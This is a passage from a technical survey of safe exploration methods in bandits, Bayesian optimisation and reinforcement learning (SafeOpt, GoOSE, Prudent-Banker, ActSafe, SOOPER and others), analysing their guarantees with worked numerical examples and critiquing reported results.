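summed over the drugs other than the best. The 1 in the numerator is the usual cost of comparing two effects. The other two terms come from having to find each drug's highest safe dose. An error in measuring toxicity shifts the estimated limit, and the ratio θ/μ converts that shift into an error in the drug's best safe effect.

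Suppose τ = 1 and two drugs have safe effects of 2 and 1.5. With δ = 0.05, the bound is about 41 patients, while its first term alone gives about 6. The bound holds even for a trial that may use every safe dose from the first patient on, so the extra 35 patients are needed to learn where the limits are, not to be cautious.

The paper's method, SafeBAI-Linear, starts at a known safe dose and works in stages. In each stage, it gives every remaining drug at the highest dose it can certify as safe, raises the certified doses, and drops drugs that can no longer be the best. The target error halves from one stage to the next, so the number of patients per drug quadruples. Higher doses also make a drug's effect easier to measure, because the effect grows while the noise stays the same.

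When no drug has a maximum dose below its safety limit, the guarantee for this method matches the lower bound up to logarithms, apart from terms that don't depend on the gaps. Starting at low doses therefore adds little to the total in a trial with very similar drugs. In other trials, the terms that don't depend on the gaps can be large. One of them is of order 1/τ⁸ for each drug, which is 256 for τ = 0.5 but 100 million for τ = 0.1. No lower bound shows that this term is unavoidable, so it may only reflect the method or its analysis.

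The search is easier if only the final choice has to be safe. In *Active Learning with Safety Constraints*, Camilleri, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2022) let the learner test any action, as a laboratory might before treating patients. They show that, in the worst case, finding a nearly best and nearly safe action takes about d²/ε² tests for a tolerance of ε, as does finding a nearly best action without constraints. Extra constraints add only logarithmic factors.

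Camilleri and colleagues' method saves tests by rejecting each action on whichever ground is easier to establish. It rejects a highly toxic drug for its toxicity, even if the drug is almost as effective as the best one, and a useless drug for its lack of effect, without finding out whether its toxicity is within the limit. Choosing tests only to compare rewards can be wasteful. In one of their examples, that strategy needs about 1/ε³ tests, while their method needs about 1/ε². Neither shortcut is available in the dosing trial if the informative test requires an unsafe dose.

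### Keeping up with a baseline

In some applications the known action is a policy already in use, and safety means not doing much worse than that policy. *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Khezeli and Bitar, 2020) requires the expected reward in each round to stay above a threshold slightly below the existing policy's expected reward. The best action always meets this threshold, so reward and safety no longer conflict in the long run. The difficulty is finding that action without falling below the threshold while exploring.

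Their method blends the baseline with random exploratory actions. If the baseline has reward 0.5, the threshold is 0.45 and an untested treatment might have reward 0, the blend can contain at most 10 per cent of the treatment. This shrinks any effect of the treatment to a tenth of its size, so the learner needs a hundred times as many readings to measure it equally well. As the learner certifies better actions as safe, it uses them as the basis for further exploration. It plays its current best guess whenever it can certify that guess as safe. Its regret is of order √T·log T.

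Conservative bandits, which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2016, apply the limit to cumulative reward instead. After every round, the learner's total must be at least a share 1−α of what the baseline would have earned. As Khezeli and Bitar note, meeting a suitable threshold in every round guarantees this condition. But a learner can satisfy the condition without meeting the threshold in every round, because reward above the required total leaves room to try worse actions later. With α = 0.1 and a baseline reward of 0.5, a learner that has played the baseline for 100 rounds may then play an action with reward 0 eleven times in a row.

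The permitted shortfall also grows with the horizon, reaching 50,000 after a million rounds in the same example. *Prudent-Banker* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026), by contrast, presents an algorithm of the same name that keeps the expected total shortfall against the baseline below a constant for any horizon, even if an adversary sets the losses in advance. The algorithm also has low regret against the best single arm.

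An earlier result by Lattimore rules this out when the baseline always plays the same arm. To keep the shortfall constant, the learner would have to play that arm almost all the time. It could then miss that another arm had become much better, so its worst-case regret would grow in proportion to T. Prudent-Banker therefore assumes a randomised baseline that gives every arm a probability of at least δ. This δ is a property of the baseline and is unrelated to the failure probability in per-round safety. A learner that follows the baseline with δ = 0.01 tries each arm at least once in a hundred rounds on average, without falling behind the baseline.

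This assumption makes the guarantee unsuitable where a single action can do unacceptable harm. A hospital would need a baseline that gives every treatment, including any dangerous ones, to at least a fraction δ of its patients.

Prudent-Banker mixes the baseline with an ordinary bandit learner, which starts with a very small weight. When the observed losses show that the baseline is clearly worse than the learner, a new phase begins in which the learner's weight doubles. The algorithm sets the weights and thresholds so that phase k adds at most 2^(k−1) to the expected shortfall if it lasts until the end of the run. If the phase ends earlier, the algorithm has gained at least 2^(k−1) on the baseline. Suppose the run ends in the fourth phase. The first three phases have gained at least 1 + 2 + 4 = 7, and the fourth loses at most 8, so the total shortfall is at most 1.

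Regret against the best arm is of order √(T/δ), up to logarithmic factors. Müller and colleagues had already proved that any algorithm with such a small shortfall must have regret of at least this order, but their upper bound was (√T)/δ. With T = 1,000,000 and δ = 0.01, the bound falls from 100,000 to 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

A rough calculation explains the factor of 1/δ. While the learner stays close to the baseline, it may play a rarely used arm only about δT times in T rounds, so it can't detect an advantage smaller than about 1/√(δT) per round. Missing an advantage of that size for T rounds adds up to a loss of about √(T/δ). If the baseline uses some arm in only one round in a million, this estimate exceeds T until the run is longer than a million rounds.

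Late feedback makes the comparison less reliable, because outcomes that haven't arrived may favour the baseline. Prudent-Banker therefore requires more evidence before it raises the learner's weight. Let D be the total delay in rounds. The shortfall against the baseline can grow like log D, and regret against the best arm is of order √(T/δ) + √(D/δ), again up to logarithms. Hu and colleagues prove a new lower bound that matches the delay term. If each of a million outcomes arrives 100 rounds late and δ = 0.01, the delay term is about 100,000, ten times the regret without delays.

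## Extending the safe set when nearby actions behave alike

A linear rule lets a learner extrapolate from a few readings to every other action. For many systems, nobody knows such a rule, and engineers know only that a small change to a setting has a small effect. That is enough to extend the set of actions certified as safe, because actions very close to one with a large safety margin must also be safe.

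### Step by step towards the limit

The assumption is that the safety margin changes by at most L per unit of distance between actions, where L is called a Lipschitz constant. If an action has margin m, every action within m/L of it is then also safe.

Suppose actions are numbers from 0 upwards and the true margin of action a is 1−a, so 1 is the last safe action. The learner knows that 0 is safe, assumes L = 2 and measures margins exactly. At 0 the margin is 1, which certifies everything up to 0.5. At 0.5 the margin is 0.5, which certifies everything up to 0.75. Each step halves the distance to the boundary, so after ten steps the distance is 1/1,024, just under 0.001. The true slope is 1, so the learner could safely have moved twice as far each time. With a more cautious limit of L = 10, each step covers a tenth of the remaining distance, and getting within 0.001 takes 66 steps.

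Measurement error stops the learner short of the boundary. If its lower estimate of each margin is 0.01 below the truth, then at distance m from the boundary it can move only (m − 0.01)/2. The amount by which m exceeds 0.01 halves with each step, so the learner approaches 0.99 but never passes it.

Now suppose that the margin starts rising again at 1.5 and that actions from 2 onwards are safe. The learner never reaches them, just as it got stuck in the example with the tablet of fixed strength. Any reading that certified them would also certify the unsafe actions in between, since those are closer to the measured action. That can't happen if the slope limit is correct. More readings don't help, because readings below 1 are equally consistent with a margin that keeps falling.

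A backup controller that can take over partway through a trial may make more settings reachable. *GoSafe* (2021) applies this idea to robots and proves convergence to the best reachable setting, which may not be the best overall.

### SafeOpt

When readings are noisy, the learner has to decide how far to trust each one and where to measure next. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced the standard method, SafeOpt. The learner chooses from a finite set of actions, and action x is safe if its expected reward f(x) is at least a threshold h, so f measures both quality and safety, as a patient's response to a treatment can. The aim is to identify a good action rather than to keep regret low during the search.

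SafeOpt models f with a Gaussian process, which treats the unknown values as jointly normal. A function called the kernel sets the correlation between the values at any two actions, which is usually higher for closer ones. Suppose each value has a standard deviation of 1 and the learner takes one reading, with noise of standard deviation 0.1. The reading reduces the standard deviation to about 0.1 at the measured action, to 0.44 at a neighbour with correlation 0.9, and only to 0.995 at an action with correlation 0.1.

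SafeOpt uses this model to compute an interval for each f(x), the estimate plus or minus √β standard deviations. It intersects each new interval with the earlier ones, so the intervals never widen. Let ℓ(x) and u(x) be the lower and upper ends of the resulting interval, and let d(x, x′) be the distance between actions x and x′. Each round has four steps.

1. SafeOpt certifies x′ if some action x that it has already certified satisfies ℓ(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h.
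2. It lists the possible expanders, the certified actions x for which u(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h for some uncertified x′. If the true value there is near the top of its interval, measuring it could extend the certified set.
3. It lists the possible maximisers, the certified actions whose upper end is at least as high as the highest lower end in the certified set.
4. It measures the action with the widest interval on either list.

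Suppose h = 0, L = 2, and three certified actions P, Q and R have intervals of 0.2 to 0.9, 0.6 to 0.8, and 0.1 to 0.4. P and Q could each be the best, because their upper ends are at least 0.6, the highest lower end. R can't be the best, but a value of 0.3 at R would certify an action 0.15 away, so R is a possible expander. SafeOpt measures P, which has the widest interval.

The expanders matter because a learner may have to try poor actions before it can certify a good one. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a simpler method that plays the certified action with the highest upper confidence bound. On 100 random functions over a 50 × 50 grid, the simpler method sometimes got stuck at a local optimum because it never measured the low-reward actions at the edge of its certified set. SafeOpt had lower regret on average.

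Sui and colleagues also replayed two existing datasets, one of film ratings and one of muscle responses in rats with spinal cord injuries. The rat dataset contained 351 electrical stimulations with 126 electrode configurations. On both datasets, an ordinary upper-confidence-bound method soon chose an option below the threshold, while SafeOpt explored much of the reachable set and, in the film data, very rarely recommended anything unsafe.

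SafeOpt's guarantee is relative to the reachable safe set. This set starts as the initial safe set and grows by repeatedly adding every action that could be certified safe if the learner knew f to within ε on the current set, until there are none left to add. On the number line with ε = 0.01, this set ends at 0.99. With probability at least 1−δ, SafeOpt never takes an unsafe action, and after t* rounds it can name an action within ε of the best one in the reachable set. Better actions outside this set, such as those beyond a gap, don't affect the guarantee.

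*Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extends the method to several safety functions and proves that the certified set never grows beyond the set that could be certified if those functions were known exactly.

### Information gain and the number of dimensions

The time t* is the first round t that satisfies

t/(βₜ·γₜ) ≥ C·(N + 1)/ε²,

where N is the number of actions reachable with exact knowledge and C depends on the noise. The term γₜ is the information gain, the most that any t readings can reveal about f. It measures the richness of the class here, much as the eluder dimension did for general classes. For readings with noise variance s² and a matrix K of correlations between the measured actions, the information is

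½ · ln det(I + K/s²),

and γₜ is its largest value over all choices of t actions.

The information gain depends on how closely the actions' values are related. If all actions have the same unknown value, 1,000 readings with s = 0.1 give ½·ln(100,001), or about 6. If 1,000 actions are unrelated, one reading of each adds ½·ln(101), or about 2.3, for a total of about 2,300. The unrelated actions are like the pharmacy's drug combinations, where a harmless result for one gave no assurance that the next was safe.

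In higher dimensions, more actions can be unrelated to one another. Suppose that along each axis between 0 and 1, points 0.25 apart are almost uncorrelated. Five such points fit on a line, 25 in a square and 625 in four dimensions. With s = 0.1 and enough readings, the information gain can therefore reach about 12, 58 and 1,440 respectively, and about 36,000 in six dimensions. Srinivas and colleagues showed in 2010 that over T rounds the information gain grows at most like d·log T for linear functions of d features. For the Gaussian kernel, a common choice for very smooth functions, their bound is of order (log T)^(d+1).

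Information gain affects t* twice, because the intervals must also be wider for a richer class. Sui and colleagues set

βₜ = 2B + 300·γₜ·ln³(t/δ),

where B bounds the square of the function's norm, a measure of how sharply f varies relative to the kernel. The required time therefore grows roughly with the square of the information gain. The constants are enormous as well. With N = 100, ε = s = 0.1, B = 1 and δ = 0.05, t* would be about 90 trillion rounds even if the information gain never exceeded 20. At round 100, with an information gain of only 5, each interval would extend more than 800 standard deviations either side of the estimate. The theorem shows that SafeOpt eventually succeeds, but it doesn't explain the good results after 100 rounds, and no practical implementation could use intervals that wide.

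### Getting there and back

SafeOpt can measure any certified action at any time, but a Mars rover has to drive to a place before it can measure anything there. It also has to avoid places that are safe in themselves but have no safe way out, such as a flat ledge whose only exit is a cliff. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) adapts the method to this case with an algorithm called SafeMDP. The learner knows where each move leads but not which places are safe.

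SafeMDP certifies a place only if the readings show that it is safe, the rover can reach it through safe places, and the rover can then return through safe places. The return condition guarantees a safe route back to the initial safe set, because each newly certified place has a safe route to the set certified one round earlier, and every place in that set has a safe route to the set before it.

The certified set can leave out some safe places, even when the learner knows every slope exactly. The learner cannot reach a safe valley whose only entrance is steep, just as it cannot reach the second region on the number line.

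*Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) allows moves with random results, such as a rover skidding on sand, if the learner knows the probabilities. A place counts as returnable only if the learner is guaranteed a way back without leaving the safe places, so a route that is safe only when the rover's wheels grip doesn't qualify.

### Learning only what the goal requires

Mapping the whole reachable set can be wasteful. On the number line, if the reward peaks at 0.3, a single measurement at 0 is enough to certify that the best action is safe. Further measurements towards 1 only determine the safety of actions the learner has no reason to take.

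*Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) presents GoOSE, which avoids this waste. An algorithm with no safety mechanism proposes an action from the possibly safe set. If the action is certified, the learner takes it. Otherwise GoOSE ranks the uncertified actions by how useful they would be for reaching the proposal, for instance by the length of the route through them. It then measures a certified action whose result could certify one of the highest-ranked actions. GoOSE repeats this until it certifies the proposal or establishes that it can't do so with accuracy ε, in which case the proposing algorithm has to choose another action.

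GoOSE's worst-case bound has the same form as SafeOpt's, because the proposals may require the learner to explore everything. In experiments, however, it needed fewer readings than SafeMDP. On 800 artificial maps, GoOSE needed about 40 per cent as many readings to find a first safe path to a target. On 64 route-finding problems with real Martian terrain, it needed 30 per cent as many, and its exploration cost was 12.7 per cent of SafeMDP's. Another method, SEO, needed 38.4 per cent as many readings as SafeMDP and had 0.7 per cent of its exploration cost, but SEO can fail to find a path that exists.

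These experiments don't test the safety theorem. Turchetta and colleagues used intervals of three standard deviations and no slope limit, because exploration is too slow with the theoretical intervals and the slope limit is hard to estimate. They also fitted each site's model to 1,000 noisy measurements from random places on the map, and they suggest these measurements could come from satellite images. A learner without such images would have to choose its kernel before seeing the terrain.

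### A cheaper way to compute the certified set

The computing time needed to update a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of readings. In *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026) replace the Gaussian process with a weighted average of nearby readings. Their method, CoLSAFE-MDP, keeps running totals for each place on the map. A new reading changes only the totals of places within a fixed distance λ, so an update takes the same time regardless of how many readings came before.

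The error of such an average has two parts. One is noise, which averages out as readings accumulate. The other arises because the readings come from places up to λ away, whose true values can differ by as much as L·λ, and more data can't remove that difference. In the experiments, L·λ is 0.08. On a map of 400 places with δ = 0.05, the error bound is 0.33 after one nearby reading and 0.10 after a hundred, and it never falls below 0.08.

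As on the number line, a permanent error stops expansion early. To certify a place from its neighbor, CoLSAFE-MDP needs the neighbor's average reading to be at least 0.16 above the threshold, with 0.08 to cover the error and 0.08 to cover the possible change between the two places. In the Mars experiment, the limit is a slope of 29 degrees, so a place with an average measured slope steeper than about 21 degrees can't be used to certify the next one, however often the rover measures it.

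CoLSAFE-MDP first explores and then maximises reward inside the certified set. Murali and colleagues prove that all visited places are safe with probability at least 1−δ and that exploration ends after a finite number of moves. The final policy is nearly optimal, but the permanent error limits how tight this guarantee can be. If rewards are at most 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, as in the experiments, total discounted reward is at most 100, and the theorem's upper bound on the shortfall is at least 16.

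The experiments compared CoLSAFE-MDP with SNO-MDP, an earlier method based on Gaussian processes. On an artificial 20 × 20 grid, both methods reached a similar best reward without visiting an unsafe place. CoLSAFE-MDP needed more iterations but took less time. The table gives the results for a 40 × 40 map of Martian terrain, about a sixth of which was unsafe.

| Mars experiment | CoLSAFE-MDP | SNO-MDP |
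|---|---|---|
| Certified places, as reported | 1,979 | 674 |
| Mean reward of the final policy | 0.981 | 0.567 |
| Safety violations | 0 | 1 |
| Time for exploration | 0.79 s | 10.73 s |
| Time for maximising reward | 35.04 s | 75.85 s |

The first row can't be right, because a 40 × 40 map has only 1,600 places. Murali and colleagues don't explain the figure, so their claim of nearly three times as many certified places is unreliable. SNO-MDP also stops expanding early by design, once the best policy seems to lie inside its certified set. The speed advantage is more convincing, since it follows from how the two methods work. The lack of violations is weaker evidence, because Murali and colleagues reused the artificial grid's slope limit instead of deriving one from the terrain.

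### When the slope limit or the kernel is wrong

The learner can't safely check the assumption on which all these guarantees depend. On the number line, suppose the learner assumes a slope limit of 0.5 when the true slope is 1. Its first measurement, an exact margin of 1 at action 0, certifies every action up to 2 as safe. But if the margin keeps falling at the true slope, it is −1 at action 2, so trying that action is unsafe.

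Readings from the safe region can mislead a learner about the slope at its edge. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system whose state is multiplied by a number a at every step. Over 100,000 steps, a disturbance shrinks to almost nothing if a = 0.9999 but grows about 22,000-fold if a = 1.0001. A learner that had tried only smaller values of a would have seen only smooth, stable behaviour.

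SafeOpt also needs a valid bound on the norm of f, which determines how wide the intervals must be. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) found that implementations usually ignore the theoretical formula and fix the interval at two, three or four standard deviations. They tested the consequences by running SafeOpt 10,000 times on a random function with norm 10, starting each run from a random safe action.

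| How SafeOpt set its intervals | Runs with an unsafe action, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Two standard deviations, as is customary | 2,862 |
| Modern formula, with the true norm of 10 | 0 |
| Modern formula, with an assumed norm of 2.5 | 1,338 |

The modern formula gives far tighter intervals than the original one, about 5 standard deviations instead of 800 when the norm is 1, the information gain is 5 and δ = 0.05. The experiment used δ = 0.01, so the guarantee allowed at most about 100 failed runs. None failed with the correct norm, but underestimating the norm by a factor of four led to 13 times the allowed number of failures.

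Assuming a very large norm to be safe can prevent any exploration, because it makes the intervals wide. Tokmak and colleagues ran SafeOpt on a function with norm 5. With an assumed norm of 25, it didn't find the optimum in the available rounds, and with an assumed norm of 1, it took unsafe actions. Fiedler and colleagues know of no practical way to derive a bound on the norm from what engineers usually know about a system. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that nobody can currently ensure that methods of this type are safe in practice as long as their safety depends on such a bound.

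The kernel can also be wrong. If it implies that values vary more slowly than they do, the true function may not belong to the class, and then no norm bound is valid. Users often adjust the kernel during a run, which changes the class while the learner is relying on it.

Fiedler and colleagues respond by taking the Gaussian process out of the safety decision. Their method, LoSBO, assumes a slope limit L and a bound E on the size of the noise. After a reading y at x, it certifies x′ if

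y − E − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h.

The proof is that the true value at x is at least y − E, and the value at x′ is lower by at most L·d(x, x′). If both bounds are correct, every action LoSBO takes is safe with certainty, not just with high probability. The Gaussian process still chooses where to measure, but a poor model can only slow the search. An engineer may well know how fast a quantity can change or how inaccurate a sensor can be, but the norm has no such everyday meaning. LoSBO still fails if the slope limit is too low, and Fiedler and colleagues don't prove that it explores the whole reachable set.

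*Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) instead drops the slope limit, which it treats as one more critical setting that a user has to get right, and certifies actions from the Gaussian process alone. This removes one assumption but makes safety depend entirely on the model that LoSBO was designed not to rely on.

Tokmak and colleagues keep the norm but estimate it from data. In each round, their method generates 1,000 random functions that fit the readings so far and computes their norms. With the settings in their experiments, it can discard nearly 80 of the largest norms and use the next one as its bound. In a test, the bound was too low for two of 200 artificial functions. The method also estimates separate norms for small regions around the measured actions, so it can use a finer grid in each region.

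The finer grids help when there are many settings to tune. On simulated robots with six and eight settings, SafeOpt hardly explored, even with a small assumed norm, because its grid was too coarse. The new method improved the reward in all six simulated tasks without a safety violation, and it safely tuned two settings of a real pendulum over 30 trials.

The estimate assumes that the norm of the true function behaves like another random draw from the same distribution as the norms of the generated functions. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption, and a system with a sudden instability just outside the certified set could easily break it. The guarantee is also looser than the usual one. With the settings in the experiments, it allows a failure probability of about 11 per cent over the whole run, with a further 1 per cent chance that this figure doesn't hold.

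## Systems in which an action changes what comes next

SafeMDP's rover could check for a way back because the effect of each move was known in advance. A learner without this information can't judge an action by its immediate effect, because a harmless action may lead to a situation in which every further action does harm.

Suppose a robot fetches goods from a cold store. It can be in the corridor, in the store, or frozen. From the corridor it can wait or enter the store. One step in the store does no harm, but a second step in a row freezes the robot for good. If the door opens from the inside, the robot can enter, pick up the goods and leave. If the door locks behind it, trying to leave and staying put both freeze it. Entering does no immediate harm in either case, so whether entering is safe depends entirely on what the robot can do next.

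A control-invariant set is a set of harmless states, each with at least one action that keeps the system in the set. The corridor and the store together form such a set if the door opens from the inside, but only the corridor does if the door locks. A backup policy is a known way of acting that keeps the system inside an invariant set, such as waiting in the corridor. A safety filter allows an action the learner proposes only if the backup policy would still work afterwards under every rule in the version space. Otherwise, it substitutes the backup policy's action.

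If the robot doesn't know which kind of door it faces, the filter replaces every "enter" with "wait". Waiting reveals nothing about the door, so the robot waits forever, as in the example of the pharmacy whose pharmacist never reported back. To find out which kind of door it is, the robot needs a safe test, such as trying a handle from the corridor, or someone to tell it. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) notes that filters are easy to add to an existing learning algorithm but can lead to arbitrarily bad exploration.

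### Learning the dynamics in a single run

A learner can avoid getting stuck in this way, where that is possible at all, by choosing safe plans for the information they provide. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, give such a method for systems of the form

x(k+1) = f⋆(x(k), u(k)) + η(k),

where x(k) is the state at step k, such as a car's position, direction and speed, u(k) is the control input and η(k) is noise. The learner knows which states and inputs are allowed but doesn't know f⋆. It has to learn from one uninterrupted run, because nobody puts the car back at the start. The guarantee needs five assumptions:

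- The noise never exceeds a known bound.
- A Gaussian process with a known norm bound describes f⋆, so that f⋆ stays in the version space with probability at least 1−δ.
- The dynamics, the policies and the model's uncertainty change at a limited rate from one state to the next.
- The system starts in a known safe set that is invariant under every rule in the version space, with a known backup policy. Within this set, the learner can steer from any state to any other in a limited number of steps.
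- The information gain, multiplied by a factor for the width of the model's intervals, grows more slowly than the number of plans.

A plan covers the next H steps. The learner can certify it if, under every rule in the version space and any noise within the bound, all states and inputs are allowed and the last state is in the safe set. To collect data, the learner finds a certified plan that, under at least one rule in the version space, passes through a point where the uncertainty about the dynamics is at least ε_d. It carries out the plan, updates its model and repeats until no such plan exists.

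SafeOpt could measure any certified action it chose. Here the learner may miss the point it was aiming for, because it predicted the route with a rule that may be wrong. It learns something anyway. If the true route stays close to the predicted one, the learner takes a reading near the intended point, where the uncertainty is also large. If the routes diverge, the learner must have passed a point where it didn't know the dynamics well. In both cases, it takes at least one reading where the uncertainty is at least ε_c, provided that

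ε_d = ε_c + L_w · (ε_c + η̄) · Σ (L + L_w)ᵏ, summing over k from 0 to H−1.

Here η̄ is the noise bound, and L and L_w limit how fast the dynamics and the uncertainty change. The sum appears because an early error can grow at every later step. With L = 1, L_w = 0.1 and negligible noise, ε_d is 2.6 times ε_c for plans of 10 steps and 117 times ε_c for plans of 50.

With probability at least 1−δ, the system never leaves the allowed states, and exploration ends after at most n* plans, where n* is the largest integer that satisfies

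n*/(β·γ) ≤ 8H / (ε_c² · ln(1 + H/σ²)).

Here, σ is the noise level, γ is the information gain and β is the factor for the interval width. For H = 10 and σ = ε_c = 0.1, the right-hand side is about 1,160. If β·γ stayed at 100, exploration could take 116,000 plans, or more than a million steps. Lengthening the plans to 50 steps without changing ε_d would multiply the limit by another 2,000 through ε_c alone.

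When exploration ends, the learner can certify a counterpart of every policy that is safe with a margin of ε and connected to the initially certified policies by a continuous path of policies that are also safe with that margin. It can't reach policies in a separate safe region, just as it couldn't cross the unsafe gap on the number line. The noise also limits how small ε can be.

Prajapat and colleagues add a version called SageDynX that, like GoOSE, learns only what the task requires. It compares the highest reward any possibly safe plan might earn with the reward the best certified plan is guaranteed to earn. If the two are close enough, it stops. Otherwise it takes another informative reading and plans again from its current state. It always keeps a certified route back to the safe set but rarely has to use it. This version also assumes the learner already knows the dynamics to within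 ε_c inside the safe set, and its guarantee covers reward only over H steps.

In simulations, a drone had to trace a heart shape and a car had to follow a track. SageDynX had about a tenth of the regret of two alternatives. One never updated its model, and the other explored for 500 steps (drone) or 1,000 steps (car) before attempting the task. Computing each control sequence for the car took about 32 milliseconds, fast enough for real-time use.

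Prajapat and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of readings and describe their method as close to optimal for very smooth dynamics. For n state variables, the lower bound contains the factor (ln(B/ε))^(n/2), where B is the norm bound, while the upper bound contains (ln(1/ε))^(2n). With four variables, B = 1 and ε = 0.01, these factors are about 21 and 200,000. The proof of the lower bound uses an ordinary bandit problem in which safety plays no part, so it can't show how many readings safety adds.

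### Exploring when no action can be certified

A filter needs at least one action it can certify, and there may be none when the model is very uncertain. Most methods then rely on a backup controller. *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (Capone, Cosner and colleagues, 2025) uses the time before the system reaches danger to collect more data.

They describe the safe set with a function h(x) that is positive inside the set and zero at its boundary. For a car following another, h could be the gap between them minus the smallest acceptable gap. The function is a control barrier function if there is always an input u for which h doesn't fall too fast. A filter based on it chooses the input closest to the one proposed, among those that satisfy

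ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. If α(h) = h, a spare gap of 10 metres may shrink at no more than 10 metres per second, and a spare gap of 1 metre at no more than 1 metre per second. At the boundary, where h = 0, the gap may not shrink at all.

When the dynamics are unknown, the learner has only an interval for ḣ under each input. The filter requires the lower end of this interval to be at least −α(h) + ε/2. Exploration starts when even the best input barely meets this requirement. The learner applies the input whose interval has the highest upper end, holds it for a short time Δt, takes a reading and checks the filter again. It repeats this until the filter can certify an input.

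The filter hasn't certified these exploratory inputs, but they are safe because they are brief. The filter keeps the system some distance from the boundary, and Capone and colleagues assume a known limit on how fast the state can change. They also assume that in every state some input keeps ḣ at or above −α(h) + ε. They prove that a limited number of readings then makes the filter work again, provided the readings come quickly enough that the system can't reach the boundary in the meantime. The printed theorem reverses the inequality for Δt, but the accompanying text correctly states that readings must be frequent.

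The required frequency can be very high. Suppose there are two state variables, each with an information gain of 5, the noise level is 0.1, ε = 0.5, δ = 0.05, the state changes at a speed of at most 2, and the other bounds are all 1. The formula then allows for about 575 readings, less than half a millisecond apart. In simulations of cruise control and a quadcopter, the method kept the system safe without any initial data.

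The learner needs a valid barrier function instead of a backup controller. Having one amounts to knowing an invariant set for a system whose dynamics the learner doesn't know. The robot outside the cold store would have to know whether the store belongs to that set, which depends on the door.

### Certifying whole policies

In reinforcement learning, the learner often acts in episodes, each starting afresh. The standard model is the constrained Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, probabilities for the next state, rewards, costs and the usual limit on expected total cost. A learner can apply the limit to every episode, including those in which it explores.

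ActSafe, a method by As and colleagues, starts from a set of policies known to meet the limit. It certifies another policy if that policy's expected cost stays within the limit under the worst model consistent with the data. In the first stage, it ignores rewards and runs the certified policy that would visit the most uncertain states and actions. The resulting data improve the model, which extends the certified set. In the second stage, it maximises reward within that set.

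As and colleagues prove that every episode meets the limit with probability at least 1−δ if the dynamics fit a Gaussian process model with a known norm bound. The final policy is close to the best the learner can reach in a given number of expansions. The number of episodes in the theorem grows at least with the sixth power of episode length, so doubling the length multiplies the number by at least 64.

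In tests with a simulated pendulum and a pole balanced on a cart, ActSafe explored for ten episodes without incurring any safety penalties. A version that ignored model uncertainty incurred some, but earned more reward at the end.

When the learner sees only camera images, ActSafe uses neural networks, and the theorem no longer applies directly. As and colleagues gave all methods 200,000 steps of initial data collection without penalising unsafe behaviour. After that, ActSafe violated the limits much less than the other methods, though it exceeded a limit once in a set of harder exploration tasks. The initial steps were less than 5 per cent of the data, but a robot that could do serious harm would have to take them in a simulator or under supervision.

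ActSafe's rewards can be poor during the first stage. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) avoids a separate stage by starting from a cautious policy, the prior, trained in a simulator or on existing data. Before taking a new action, the paper's method, SOOPER, adds the cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking that action and following the prior from then on. If the total is below the limit, it takes the action; otherwise it follows the prior.

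Suppose the limit is 10 and the robot has already incurred a cost of 4. SOOPER allows an action with an estimated remaining cost of 5 but not one with an estimated remaining cost of 7. The prior serves as a backup policy, and the check ensures that it can still keep the total cost within the limit after the next action.

SOOPER trains its new policy in episodes simulated with the learned model. A simulated episode ends when the prior policy would take over, and the new policy then receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward the prior would earn from there. The new policy therefore learns to avoid a takeover only when it can do better than the prior. A bonus for visiting uncertain states also makes it explore.

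The prior must meet the demanding condition that its expected cost from every state is no higher than that of the best policy that meets the limit. Given this, Wendl and colleagues prove that all N episodes meet the limit with high probability and that regret is of order Γ^(7/2)·√N, where Γ is the information gain. If Γ were only 20, Γ^(7/2) would be about 36,000. Ignoring constants, and if an episode can lose at most 1, the bound would then be uninformative for the first 1.3 billion episodes.

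SOOPER learned far faster than that in practice. On five simulated tasks whose dynamics differed from those used to train the prior, it met the cost limit throughout and did at least as well as any other method that met it. Wendl and colleagues then trained a real remote-controlled car to reach a goal behind three tyres, making 60 control decisions a second. Over five repetitions, SOOPER ended with about twice the prior's reward and met the limit throughout training. These versions used neural networks to estimate uncertainty, so the results support the design but don't test the theorem's assumptions.

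### Regret under episode limits and step limits

As with a known safe arm in a bandit, a known safe policy leaves little room to explore if its margin is small. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, determine how much this increases regret with finitely many states and actions. Their learner must keep expected cost within the limit in every episode, which they call a hard constraint. It doesn't know the transition probabilities or the average costs, and an adversary sets the losses.

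The learner explores by choosing at random between a known policy and an uncertain one at the start of each episode. Suppose the limit on expected cost is 0.5, the known policy has an expected cost of 0.4, and the uncertain one might have an expected cost of 0.9. The learner can run the uncertain policy with probability 0.2, because 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.5. The constraint therefore holds in every episode, even though the policy run in about a fifth of them may be over the limit.

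Let s be the margin of the known policy and ρ the largest margin that any policy has. The new method, MA-OPS, first searches for a policy with a margin of at least ρ/2 and then uses it in place of the original one. Over T episodes its regret is of order

√T/ρ + 1/(sρ),

ignoring logarithms, the length of an episode and the numbers of states and actions. Keeping the original policy gives a bound of order √T/s. With s = 0.01, ρ = 0.1 and a million episodes, the bound falls from 100,000 to 11,000.

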